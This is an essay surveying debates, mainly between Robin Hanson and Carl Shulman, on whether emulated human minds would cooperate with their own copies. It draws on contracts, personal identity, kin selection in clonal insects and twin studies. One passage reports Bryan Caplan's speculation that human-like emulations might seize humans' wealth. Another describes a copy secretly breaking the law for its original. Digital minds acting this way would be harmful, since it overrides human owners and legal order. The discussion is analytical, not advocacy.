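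Holding a clan together by contract might cost more than Hanson suggests, because courts would have to tell the copies apart. Every copy of John has the same manner and childhood memories, so one John can answer another's security questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about today's AI agents, starts from a similar difficulty. Agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so the law must first establish which AI did the harm. Joint liability avoids the difficulty when an outsider sues, since she only has to show that some John cheated her. It doesn't help when one John accuses another of emptying his account. To settle that dispute, the clan would need reliable records of who split from whom and when, which Hanson expects emulations to want.

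Hanson concedes to Shulman that for any range of tasks there will be some efficient scale of training, at which all the workers are copies of one intensively trained emulation. He grants that these workers would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason to expect the same on much larger scales. He also suspects that evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility. He offers no evidence for this trade-off, and it is a weaker objection to Shulman's proposal to search for the rare people who are already both able and willing.

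### Agreeing to terms before the copy exists

Contracts between an emulation and her future copy have an unusual advantage because she can settle the terms while there is still only one of her. Under those terms, the copy will start with certain resources, and her life will end when she can no longer pay to live. When the copy wakes up, she remembers agreeing to this, whereas no human child agrees to the terms of its birth. Hanson grants that the economy would still select, to some extent, for people who accept such deals peacefully.

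The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a more extreme bargain in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*. Thousands of copies pool their retirement savings, and on retirement day all of them disappear except one chosen at random. In another of his examples, running at normal speed costs $100 a year, each copy has saved $10, and savings earn 1 percent a year. The interest on one copy's savings lets her run indefinitely at a thousandth of normal speed. If a thousand copies pool their savings, the interest on the $10,000 lets one of them run indefinitely at normal speed.

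The total experience per year is the same either way. But Hanson told Fitch that very slow retirees would be like ghosts, out of touch and easy to ignore, so an emulation might prefer the lottery. She accepts the lottery before forking, when she can't know which copy she will be. On retirement day, 999 copies lose. Each could still have a slow retirement if she got her 10 dollars back.

Someone then has to hold the losers to the deal. Fines and prison do little to deter a copy with an hour left. Hanson's arrangement partly avoids this problem because ending a copy doesn't require her cooperation. The owner of the hardware stops the machine when the rent runs out, and the pension account pays only the winner. The contract needs little outside enforcement as long as the owner controls the machine and the copy cannot escape to another one.

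A copy who accepts retirement can still do damage beforehand. Fitch describes a spur, close to retirement, who secretly breaks the law to benefit the emulation she was copied from. Punishing the spur would be pointless, so the law would have to hold whoever gained liable. Joint liability could do that, and Hanson thinks archived copies could help courts establish what someone knew and intended. This works only if the clan can afford the damages. If the spur has access to weapons, or to a secret worth more than everything the clan owns, an employer would have good reason to want the loyalty that Shulman describes.

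Promises made to the spur would be harder to enforce. If a clan promises her a slow retirement and then erases her, she no longer exists to complain. Her copy-siblings might object, since they could be next, but they would first have to find out, which would be difficult in clans that keep their members from observing one another.

### Whether strong clans would trade with strangers

Too much cooperation inside a clan could also be bad for business. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson disagrees with futurists who think new ways to cooperate will transform the economy. They usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He says such failures are a tiny part of what goes wrong in a modern economy, and people already have decent remedies, such as talking and reputation.

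People also give up opportunities to cooperate more closely. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members lived, worked and married close together for generations. Industry needed people who would change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with colleagues from other families, and Hanson says it had to suppress strong clans to get them. Copies have even stronger reasons than relatives to favour each other, so he expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. Nepotism could also make experts less reliable, since an auditor may be tempted to favour another copy of the same person.

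A commenter on Overcoming Bias expected his own copies to be perfectly altruistic towards each other. He predicted that clans would try to be self-sufficient, though he admitted that this would probably be a terrible decision. Suppose hardware costs 1 dollar an hour, and a clan of brilliant lawyers needs three hours to do engineering work that a clan of engineers can do in one. The lawyers would pay 3 dollars to do the work themselves or about 1 dollar to hire an engineer. Self-sufficiency would save them money only if checking the engineer's hour of work cost more than 2 dollars.

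Clans that distrust outsiders would thus still have good reason to trade with them. Several readers of Overcoming Bias objected to Hanson's further claim that strong cooperation within groups crowds out cooperation between them. One thought he had it backwards, arguing that cooperation with outsiders allows specialisation and that new tools might improve cooperation both inside and outside the clan. Another, who had been studying reputation systems, agreed that giant clans would have drawbacks but saw no reason why better reputation systems would make anyone less flexible. Someone, apparently Hanson, conceded in reply that cooperation need not have such drawbacks, but said that every method he knew of did.

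A third reader asked whether nepotism depends on peculiarities of human minds. The question matters for artificial minds in general, but emulations would inherit those peculiarities. Someone else suggested that clans could keep their own goals while trading skills with unrelated groups, as bacteria trade genes for antibiotic resistance. That would require separating a skill from the mind that has it, and Hanson assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to do so.

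His advice to firms also fits poorly with his prediction that a few clans will dominate each occupation. A firm trying to avoid depending on one clan may find that three clans supply nearly all the lawyers. It can divide the work among them, but the three may form a coalition, and Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to create heavy lobbying costs inside firms and cities. He suggests that clans could buy shares in the firms where their members work, which would at least give them a reason to care whether those firms made money.

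### Obedient workers and altered ones

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson has misjudged the kind of people employers would copy. Writing on Econlib in June 2016, he noted that Hanson keeps drawing conclusions from how humans typically behave, while also saying that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people they can find, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Workers like that would probably keep their contracts. But they would be loyal to the boss, and a clan of them might be a weak negotiator.

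Hanson accepts part of this. He told Fitch that schools and large organisations already reward obedience, and that he expects the trend to continue among emulations. He still regards the result as recognisably human. In a comment under Caplan's post, he added that controlling emulations would not always be easy, and compared it to shareholders' control of public companies.

Caplan also asks why owners would not threaten emulations with pain or death. Hanson writes in his book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain, which suggests it does not work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if their employers tried it, and that the slave-labour systems of Stalin and Hitler, where quitting meant death, used it freely. Hanson also argues that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves, but he puts wages only within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware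 and utilities. At the top of that range, an owner who paid only those costs would keep three-quarters of what the emulation earned. Contracts would therefore protect an emulation only if she could refuse to be copied and a court would take her side.

If employers chose less docile people, Caplan would worry about the humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy. A vast population of emulations might decide to take that wealth. Assuming that every generation of emulations is equally risky, he calculates that a 0.5 percent chance of this per generation would add up to about 40 percent per human year, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Hanson hopes that emulations would hesitate to rob humans because they would rely on the same legal and financial system themselves. In a shorter Econlib post, Caplan concluded that robot-like emulations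 would leave humans in charge, and that human-like ones would probably do terrible things to humans.

Alexander doubts that emulations would stay human-like for long. Hanson allows for a limited range of "tweaks" to their minds, but Alexander expects competition to push these much further. Employers could give workers the equivalent of powerful stimulants that act only on the useful parts of the brain. They could also control workers' reward centres so that a worker never wanted to think about anything except her task. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery. Such a worker would do her job regardless of her contract or her feelings about her clan.

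Hanson expects a strong rule of law to limit slavery. Alexander answers that even if slavery morally horrifies 99 percent of people, an economy of copies can be built from the 1 percent who don't mind. How soon this would happen depends on how hard minds are to alter. Hanson assumes that it is very hard, but Alexander points out that existing drugs can suppress sexual desire, and that mass trials on copies, like those in Shulman's paper, would speed up brain research. Hanson's era of clans might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would feel like millennia to its fast-running inhabitants, giving them a long time to find ways to alter minds.

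## The case that copies would be rivals

Shulman's argument requires copies who are willing to be shut down for a shared aim, while Hanson's requires only that copies keep their bargains. Sceptics doubt that copying a person does much to produce the willingness Shulman requires, because most people's aims are partly about themselves and a copy inherits those aims.

Katja Grace, who led the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote in her notes on the book that she expected copies to agree strongly about the world at large, such as whether it should be more capitalist or whether working in technology is admirable. But she suspected that many, perhaps most, coordination failures come from people wanting things for themselves. If you copy someone who wants money, you probably get two people who each want the money for themselves.

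### The same wish with a different beneficiary

The wish that "I get the money" is a self-regarding preference, meaning that it refers to whoever has it. Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, gives the example of two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in identical hospital wards. Both hear that D faces hours of painful surgery and that E should recover smoothly. Each wishes not to be D. Neither could find any difference between the two wishes, but only E's is satisfied.

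Nolan examines a theory by the philosopher David Lewis, who represented a wish as a set of possible individuals. The wish to have red hair is the set of all possible red-haired people, and it comes true for you if you are in the set. The wish for a warm world is the set of everyone who lives in a warm world, so it comes true for all of a world's inhabitants or none. Two forks live in the same world, so they can't conflict over a wish of that sort. They can conflict over a wish that could come true for one and not the other, provided that what they want is scarce. They wouldn't conflict over red hair, because both can have it.

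Nolan thinks Lewis's scheme fails for some wishes, such as those about worlds where the wisher doesn't exist. Many people would want the Axis to lose the Second World War even if it meant they were never born. Two forks would fully share such a wish, and either could hold it while expecting to be deleted. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that such wishes guide much of what anyone does in their daily work.

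Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how people come to favour themselves, since nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. One commenter suggested that the brain only needs to point at whoever it belongs to, much as a memory address picks out different data when it is copied to a computer with different files. On this account, forking a mind copies its idea of "me" exactly, but in the copy that idea refers to the copy rather than the original.

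If self-interest instead contained a detailed description of the person, fixed before the fork, both forks would fit it and neither would have a reason to put herself first. Dai doesn't think people start out that way, though they might conceivably turn themselves into such agents. In another of Dai's models, an agent begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same one. Two forks of this kind would stop caring about each other as soon as one saw a blue wall and the other a green one. Nobody knows which model, if any, is right for humans.

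Dai also gives a numerical example in which an egoist is about to be copied. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give, because if he has an even chance of waking up as either copy, giving is worth 1 unit to him on average and taking is worth half a unit. But the chooser takes the 1 unit, because it is still an egoist and the other copy no longer counts as "me".

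### One house, one job, one husband

Suppose Ann is an emulation who owns a $400,000 house, works as the county's only bridge inspector, and is married to Tom. She forks into two copies, B and C, and nobody has decided beforehand who keeps what.

The two Anns agree about a great deal. Both want the county to replace its worst bridge before it collapses, and they will vote, lobby and donate for it. Both want Ann's mother looked after, and having two of them helps, since either can make the Sunday visit. They share a religion, and they agree even on small matters such as how to load a dishwasher.

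The two copies can sell the house and take 200,000 dollars each, which is half of what each remembers owning. The county has only one post, so they can split the salary or compete for the job. Sharing Tom is harder, because both want him to be happy but B wants to be the one he is with. Each also knows the other's passwords and which argument would persuade Tom.

In Hanson's lawyer example, the original keeps everything. That rule would settle who owns the house, but C could still want it. C also remembers being married for ten years to a man who is now married to someone else.

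Unlike humans, emulations can copy some of the things they would otherwise fight over. If Tom is an emulation too, he can fork on the same night, and a house in virtual reality should be cheap to duplicate. The copied teams Hanson describes use the same approach. It may well remove the most painful conflicts, but the copies would still be rivals for the bank balance and the job, because the county still needs only one inspector.

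### Selling the same labour

Economists call two workers perfect substitutes if an employer can swap one for the other and lose nothing. B and C come about as close to that as any two workers could. An engineer with a rare skill can usually charge extra because she is hard to replace, but B can't if C is available and has the same skill and the same need for work.

In 1994, Hanson described a contract lawyer who, deciding whether to be copied, weighs the pleasure of extra company against the added competition for wages. He later told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would end up covering the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Suppose hardware costs 1 dollar an hour, and training costs 10,000 dollars and lasts for 5,000 hours of work. Training then adds 2 dollars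 to the hourly wage if there is one trained copy, but only a fifth of a cent if there are a thousand.

It matters whether two copies of the same person count as two competitors. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of Ann and 900 posts that pay 10 dollars an hour. The hundred without work earn nothing, so any of them would gain by offering to work for 9 dollars, and then somebody offers 8. All 1,000 would like the wage to stay at 10 dollars, but each would also like to be employed.

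If the copies pooled their pay, each would get 9 dollars an hour, or 8 after rent, whereas free competition could push the wage down until they had almost nothing left after rent. So they have strong reasons both to form a cartel and to cheat on it, which is the usual problem with cartels. In his wage argument, Hanson assumes there are enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep pay high, though he thought some families of copies might limit their numbers through informal arrangements alone.

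Copies may instead become allies when customers choose between lineages. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Shulman imagines millions of programmers copied from one person, Alice. When a new programming language arrives, copies of another person, Bob, offer the same service for less. The Alices now all face eviction together, which gives them a strong reason to side with each other. Whether copies see each other as competitors or allies may therefore depend on whether the threat to their jobs comes from inside or outside the copy-clade.

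A copy could also escape the competition by changing. Hanson expected a member of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different in some way, including in her values, and cited twins as a precedent. If C retrains as a tunnel inspector, B can keep inspecting bridges. But C then becomes less like B, and their likeness was the reason for expecting them to trust each other.

### Remembering only the cost

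A participant in the discussion of Grace's notes wanted to value all his copies equally and expected them to be fairly altruistic towards each other at first, but he thought this would wear off. If he made a sacrifice to help a copy, he would remember the sacrifice but not the benefit. Repeated experience could train him to stop helping, even if he still believed it was worthwhile overall.

Suppose B gives up an evening to save C three evenings of work, a net gain of two evenings between them. If Ann had done this for her own future self, she would later have enjoyed the three free evenings and perhaps learned to plan ahead more often. B learns only that helping C means losing an evening, because, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, each person is connected only to their own nervous system. People neglect their future selves even though they will experience the results, so it would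 be surprising if they treated copies better.

Another participant expected to feel instinctively that copies were separate but related people, whatever his philosophical views. He thought he would find excuses for taking a little extra, and might tell himself that he had been working harder than the others. Each copy remembers all of her own work but sees only some of the others' work, so B and C could each sincerely believe that she had done 60 percent of the total.

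These predictions come from introspection, and there are reasons to think the effect would be smaller. People get some reward from helping, such as thanks, or the sight of somebody enjoying a present. The argument is also about one-way help. If C returns the favour every time, B has a memory of three free evenings to set against each one she gave up. Resentment also takes time to develop, so the effect would matter most for copies who live alongside each other for years, and hardly at all for a copy who runs for an hour.

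### Twins, ideologues and clans

Hanson himself doubted in 2008 that early copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel, even if some of them were ideologues. Shulman had suggested in the debate that whoever first emulated a brain could scan people with a common ideology and copy them into a cartel of unprecedented size and cohesion. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Hanson asked in reply. He argued that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal".

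This is thin evidence, though the ideologues are the more interesting half of it. They agree about the world at large, which is where Grace expects copies to agree, and they still split, often over who should lead or what the doctrine currently requires. Copies of one ideologue would at least begin with the same reading of the doctrine, but they would also begin with the same opinion about who should lead. If each copy thinks it should be the leader, sharing that opinion won't help keep them together.

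Shulman answered that the copies would know that if their cartel broke up, they would face a ruinous competition none of them wanted. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he expected them to vote on disputes and coerce each other into accepting the results. He thereby conceded quite a lot to the sceptics, since people wholly devoted to a shared aim shouldn't need much coercing.

Hanson is confident in clans in *The Age of Em*, but much of his 2008 worry about copies survives in the rules that keep clan members apart. He expects only one member of each clan in any social setting, because more would complicate relationships. The two forecasts also cover different periods, since in 2008 he was talking about the first copies, while the book describes a settled society in which competition has already favoured clans that govern themselves well.

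### People who would rather not have a copy

Some people object to being copied at all. One forum user said that if he found he had been copied, his first thought would be to end his own life and leave the copy as his only continuation, though he doubted he would have the willpower. He wanted only one version of himself to exist, preferably whichever had the best prospects. He would make an exception for copies who could regularly synchronise their memories. Before a split he would care about both future copies, but he thought they would stop caring about each other as soon as it happened. He said competition was only part of his objection, since he disliked the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics for the same reason.

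Another described his copy as a separate person who happened to share his memories and motives. He said the copy would be his greatest friend in some ventures and his worst enemy in others. In a different discussion, about a poll on how much people would value extra copies of themselves, a reader complained that there was no way to answer that a copy would be bad.

Others were delighted by the prospect. One wanted at least eleven copies, each in a different line of work, and another pictured them all buying a mansion together. These are a few self-selected people guessing how they would feel in a situation nobody has been in, so we can't infer from their answers how common any of the attitudes is. The answers do show that someone can dislike the idea of having copies without wanting to fight them. The man who wants only one of himself, and doesn't much mind which, might fit Shulman's argument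 better than the sceptics'.

### Generosity and bargains

Nearly all of this counts against generosity between copies, but it is a much weaker argument against cooperation that benefits both sides. Suppose both of Dai's egoists face the same choice. If each takes, each gets 1 unit, and if each gives, each gets 2. If one takes while the other gives, the taker gets 3 and the giver gets nothing, so neither should rely on the other's good nature. But both would gain from a binding agreement to give. The man who predicted that his altruism would fade still expected to cooperate with his copies for a long time, because he trusted himself and so would spend less on enforcing contracts.

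One forum user proposed that a newly woken copy should immediately sign a contract to forfeit her life savings if she ever failed to act altruistically towards other copies who had signed. Someone objected that if signing contracts were enough, people would already be coordinating as well as they usefully could. This is a fair objection to the hope that contracts will make copies selfless, but a weaker one to Hanson, who wants contracts only to keep copies honest.

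The sceptics also describe people as they are now, before anyone has chosen whom to copy. Shulman's groups would copy only minds that had passed their loyalty tests. Even without deliberate selection, attitudes to copying would affect who gets copied. The man who wants eleven copies of himself would supply at least eleven emulations, compared with one from the man who wants only one of himself.

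## Whether a copy would care about its copies

The three views differ first on how much a person would already care about their copies when copied, and how far somebody could increase that concern. The sceptics expect little concern, while Shulman's view requires a great deal from at least some people. Hanson's view requires less, though a clan would presumably be cheaper to run if its members were fond of each other.

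### What Parfit thought mattered

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause, matter in survival, and that identity does not. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as remembering a wedding or carrying out a plan made that morning. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being eight, but she has strong links to herself at seventy-nine, who had strong links to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back to childhood. Most people assume that when they want to survive, they want some future person to be them, but Parfit thought they really want these relations, which nearly always accompany identity.

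In ordinary life, personal identity and what matters in survival go together, but copying can separate them. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a case in which researchers scan Dave without harming him and start the upload, leaving a BioDave and a DigiDave. Chalmers points out that it is hard to say both are Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, even though they may already be thinking different things. We could say that only BioDave is Dave, but this raises the question of whether DigiDave would have been Dave if the scan had destroyed the original body. Some philosophers accept that he would, which makes one person's survival depend on what happened to somebody else. On Parfit's view, Dave's relation to each successor contains what matters in survival, so he has no more reason to dread having two successors than having one. Chalmers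 considers this the best reply for someone who thinks uploading preserves the person, though he is unsure whether it does.

Parfit's claim thus gives Ann a reason to care about both B and C, but it gives B much less reason to care about C. B remembers nothing that C has done since the fork, and C is not carrying out any plan that B has made since then. They are connected only through Ann. We could trace a chain back from B to Ann and forward to C, but people who hope to survive usually hope that someone will later remember being them, and C will never remember being B.

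Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. He says that if someone killed him and spared the twin, he would still die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. Unlike the twin, a copy-sibling has a shared past as well as the likeness, so it seems to fall somewhere between the twin and a true successor.

Hanson's comparison with a party forgotten after too much drink makes it harder to dismiss the copy-sibling. Suppose a man wakes up remembering nothing after ten o'clock. No memory leads from the man at two in the morning to the man who wakes up. What connects them is the man at ten o'clock, whom both remember being. An hour after the fork, B is connected to C in much the same way. If the drinker needn't fear the morning, perhaps B needn't fear deletion as long as C carries on. (Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain, or the same running program,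 can still object that the drinker has one and B doesn't.)

If B is deleted, she loses all the experience she has had since the copying, whether that is an hour or ten years. After ten years, C will also have become someone quite different from B. So even a person who accepts the whole argument should become less willing to be replaced by a copy-sibling as the two diverge. Parfit's view fits Shulman's short-lived workers much better than it fits two copies with long careers behind them.

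### What philosophers say about the teletransporter

Philosophers often discuss these questions using an imaginary teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. The PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers has twice asked whether the traveller survives. Chalmers reports that in 2009, 38 percent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31 percent towards death. The answers largely followed people's theories of identity. Those who held a psychological view favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those who held a biological view favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

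The organisers repeated the question in 2020, when 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, and 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent death. The second survey covered a much broader group of departments, and its headline figures left out people who skipped the question, so we can't conclude that anyone had changed their mind. The organisers also added a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of those who answered, 27.5 percent thought the person would survive and 54 percent thought the person would die. Part of the gap between the two questions probably comes from doubts about whether software can be conscious, since 39 percent of respondents in the survey accepted that some future AI systems would be. Such doubts might stop a philosopher from being scanned, but they would matter less to an emulation who was already running and felt sure she was conscious.

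We can't learn about copy-siblings from either question, because in both the original is gone and one successor remains. Shulman himself says that the 2009 question covers only descendants. A better question, which no large survey of philosophers seems to have asked, would involve a machine that builds the duplicate on Mars but fails to destroy the traveller on Earth. If an attendant offered five minutes later to kill her painlessly, a traveller who had stepped into the booth cheerfully might refuse, because she and the duplicate have become siblings.

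The percentages also matter less than they seem to, because recruiters need only a few suitable people. If scanning destroyed the brain, people who expected that to kill them would rarely volunteer, so the first emulations would lean towards the survival view. The larger uncertainty is whether people who tick "survival" would feel and act accordingly when they were about to be deleted.

### Making copies care before the fork

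Shulman argues that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make her copies care about each other. If A is going to become B and C, and cares equally about both, she will probably get more of what she wants if B and C also care equally about one another.

For example, Ann values an hour of B's free time exactly as much as an hour of C's, so she wants B to help whenever C would save more hours than B would spend. Let *w* be the weight B gives to C's hours compared with her own. B then helps when *w* times the hours saved exceeds the hours spent. If *w* is one half, B will refuse to spend 2 hours to save C 3, leaving the pair an hour worse off than if she had helped. If *w* is 2, B will spend 3 hours to save C 2, which also leaves the pair an hour worse off. B's choices always match Ann's wishes only if *w* is exactly 1.

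The conclusion depends on Ann caring equally about B and C. She might not, especially if B will keep her house and name while C starts from nothing. Suppose Ann values an hour of C's time half as much as an hour of B's. By the same reasoning, she should want C to share that valuation and spend three of C's own hours to save B two. A self-centred original would therefore have a reason to create a devoted servant, and Shulman's argument does not rule this out.

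It also matters who makes the copies care about each other. When B later forks, she has a reason to make her own copies care about each other, but no reason of this kind to make them care about C's. If nobody acts until then, Ann's copy-clade will consist of small groups whose members care about each other but not particularly about copies in other groups. If Ann acts before the first fork, and the change lasts, all her copy-descendants inherit it.

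After the fork, a self-concerned B no longer has the motive to become more caring, because any kindness to C would be a loss to her and a benefit to C. Wei Dai's egoist is in the same position after being copied. B would be delighted if somebody trained C to be more caring, but she would rather not change herself, and C feels the same way about B. They could agree to undergo the training together, but that would be a bargain between two self-interested people, and each would need some assurance that the other wouldn't back out. The motive may last a short time after the fork if the two wake up in identical rooms and neither yet knows which one she is, but it ends when one of them finds out that she gets the house.

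The simplest way Ann could use the time before the fork is to commit herself, for instance by putting her savings into an account that pays both copies equally, or by signing an agreement about which copy will leave the machine first. These commitments control what B and C do, at least in the situations Ann foresaw, but they don't make either fond of the other.

Training, through trials like those Shulman describes, could change the copies' feelings themselves. Ann might run trial forks, watch how the pairs treated each other, and use the preparation that worked best on herself before the real fork. But she would have to be willing to change, and if she wants her successors to remain recognisably her, deeply altering whom she loves would remove some of the connectedness she was trying to preserve. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the pairs from the trials.

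An investor can avoid most of this by scanning somebody who already feels the right way. Ann can't use that method on herself, because it requires choosing among candidates. The people who can choose may care more about the return on their money than about how Ann's successors get on.

### Hamilton's rule and a weight of one

Evolutionary biologists have studied weights like *w* for decades, because natural selection should remove any creature that gives up its own offspring to help others. William Hamilton showed in 1964 how such creatures could persist. His rule, as given in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues, 2017), is that selection favours helping when C < rB, where C is the reproductive cost to the helper, B is the recipient's extra reproduction, and r is how closely the two are related. The value of r is one half for full siblings and one for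 clones.

An act might leave the helper with 2 fewer offspring and the recipient with 3 more. Between siblings, the recipient's gain counts by half, as 1.5, which is less than 2, so selection works against helping. The gain would have to exceed 4 offspring for selection to favour helping. Between clones, the full 3 counts, and selection favours it. If everyone involved would otherwise have had equally many offspring, selection favours dying for siblings when it saves more than two of them, and dying for clones when it saves more than one. At a weight of one, a clone's own reproduction counts no more than another clone's. Ann wanted B and C to use the same weight, though she reached it by thinking about their welfare and Hamilton by counting offspring.

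The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes that altruism in the biological sense requires no intention to help. Hamilton's rule describes which tendencies spread over generations, and it doesn't imply that two creatures will be kind to each other because their genes match. In *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (1979), the biologist Richard Dawkins rejects the similar idea that selection should favour universal altruism because all members of a species share most of their genes. A gene for helping spreads by outcompeting its alternatives, so its help has to go disproportionately to other carriers.

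The first identical twins in a species whose members never help their siblings would ignore each other too, even though their relatedness is one. For helping to evolve, a mutation has to produce a tendency to help, and the help has to reach other carriers of the mutation over many generations. The animals also need some way of directing it, such as staying close to the nest or recognising a smell. Genetic identity maximises the evolutionary benefit of helping, but the tendency to help still has to evolve.

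Competition can cancel the reward. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, note that when relatives live together, higher relatedness often goes with more competition between them for local resources. This problem is acute for copies who do the same job. If B helps C win a post that would otherwise have gone to D, another copy of Ann, the copy-clade has gained nothing from B's help.

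### Wasps and aphids with sterile soldiers

Some animals treat their clones as the rule suggests. The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in moth eggs. According to *Long-read genome assembly of the Japanese parasitic wasp Copidosoma floridanum*, one wasp egg produces more than 2,000 genetically identical individuals. They grow up inside the caterpillar, eating it. Most become adult wasps, but others become soldiers with large jaws, which attack competitors inside the caterpillar and never reproduce.

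A mother often lays one male and one female egg in the same caterpillar, so a clone of brothers shares it with a clone of sisters. The female soldiers then bite nearly all the males to death. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* presents a model in which this improves the reproductive success even of the males who die, because it helps their surviving clone brothers reproduce. A few males can mate with all the females in the brood, and the rest would mostly get in the way. The model's best killing rate is about 94 to 98 percent, which leaves 20 to 60 out of 1,000 brothers and agrees well with counts from the field. The paper compares the killing to programmed cell death, although the males are killed by their sisters and don't sacrifice themselves.

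Even in this species, aggression does not always decrease with relatedness. Dunn and her co-workers put single soldiers in a dish with embryonic tissue of the opposite sex, taken from a more or a less closely related brood, and watched for an hour to see whether they bit it. Over 244 trials, soldiers of both sexes attacked the closer relatives more, though the researchers had expected the opposite from theory and earlier experiments. In a further 63 trials with two soldiers of opposite sexes, no soldier attacked the other. These trials don't show that clones fight, because a male and a female cannot come from the same egg and so are not clones. The researchers suggest that the attacks might be a side effect of whatever soldiers use to recognise other species.

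Aphids reproduce by cloning, but most species produce no soldiers. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* reports that only about 1 percent of aphid species are social. It also gives an estimate of at least 17 independent origins of sociality in aphids, more than in ants, termites, wasps and bees combined. Cloning seems to make sociality unusually easy to evolve.

Different aphid clones may settle on the same plant, so a soldier can end up defending members of other clones. *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition*, a study of pea aphids, mentions this mixing as something that can hinder the evolution of soldiers. The resources that soldiers require are another likely obstacle. In the social species *Ceratovacuna japonica*, the soldiers' ability to defend their colony varies between places not very far apart, and *Positive geographic correlation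 between soldiers' weapon size and defensive prowess* suggests that aggressive clones may become rarer where there are few predators to fight. The individuals that sacrifice themselves also tend to be those with the least to lose. In some horned aphids, only the youngest larvae become soldiers, and *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* connects this with their low reproductive value. An emulation group that followed the same logic would delete the copies with the least experience, which is roughly what Shulman proposes.

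These animals show that selection can produce extreme self-sacrifice among clones when the benefit outweighs the loss and goes mostly to other clones. They can't show how a human mind would react to being copied. A wasp larva has no life plans to give up, whereas an emulation would start with an adult's ambitions and fear of death. But an emulation could also understand Shulman's argument and decide to act on it, so its self-sacrifice wouldn't depend on a mutation.

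### Identical and fraternal twins

Human twins have the kind of mind that would be uploaded. Identical twins have a relatedness of one, and fraternal twins have a relatedness of one half on average, but both grow up with a sibling of the same age. If people respond to the difference in relatedness, identical twins should treat each other better than fraternal twins do.

*Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) reports a prisoner's dilemma played by 59 identical and 37 fraternal twin pairs, aged about 11 to 83. The identical twins cooperated more often and were more likely to keep cooperating. This is the closest experiment to the question about copies, but the pairs presumably went home together afterwards, so a twin may have cooperated to avoid a quarrel on the way as well as out of concern for the other.

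Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, found a more awkward result in children. They gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of twins in Singapore, aged seven to nine, a game in which they pulled for marbles. When the twins had to take turns at being rewarded, the fraternal pairs competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when success always rewarded both children, so that they had nothing to compete for, the identical pairs competed markedly more. They fought over which end of the apparatus each would use. Loh and Elliott suggest that dominance between identical twins may be uncertain or unstable. If so, the problem might be worse for copies, because neither B nor C would have any habit of giving way to the other, and both would remember being the only Ann.

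*Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports on 883 six-year-olds who did a task both for themselves and for their co-twin. The researchers found no evidence that identical twins worked harder for each other than fraternal twins did. Twins' efforts for each other were about as closely matched in identical pairs as in fraternal pairs, which the researchers take as support for the role of reciprocity.

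In the largest of these studies, Tornero and her co-workers telephoned 503 identical and 940 fraternal twins from the Murcia region of Spain, aged 47 to 73, and asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins of the same sex 7.44. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half the difference between women and men. The type of twin made no detectable difference to answers about hitting or hurting someone to defend the twin.

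The fraternal score is strikingly high. Hamilton's rule doesn't favor giving one's life to save one sibling, because the sibling's life counts for only half as much as one's own. Even for an identical twin, the two lives only count equally. The answers must mostly reflect love, family duty, or what people think a decent person would say over the telephone. Doubling the relatedness raised the average score by about 6 percent. We can't infer the weight people give a twin's life from a ten-point scale of agreement, but these answers show little sign of that weight rising from one half to one.

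Tornero and colleagues also checked whether twins were responding to their real relatedness or to what their families had told them. Identical twins whose families had called them fraternal averaged 7.86, and fraternal twins who believed they were identical averaged 7.68. The researchers conclude that twins behave according to their true type. But the second group had only 28 people, and their answers varied so widely that the average could easily be off by half a point, which is more than any of the differences the check was meant to detect.

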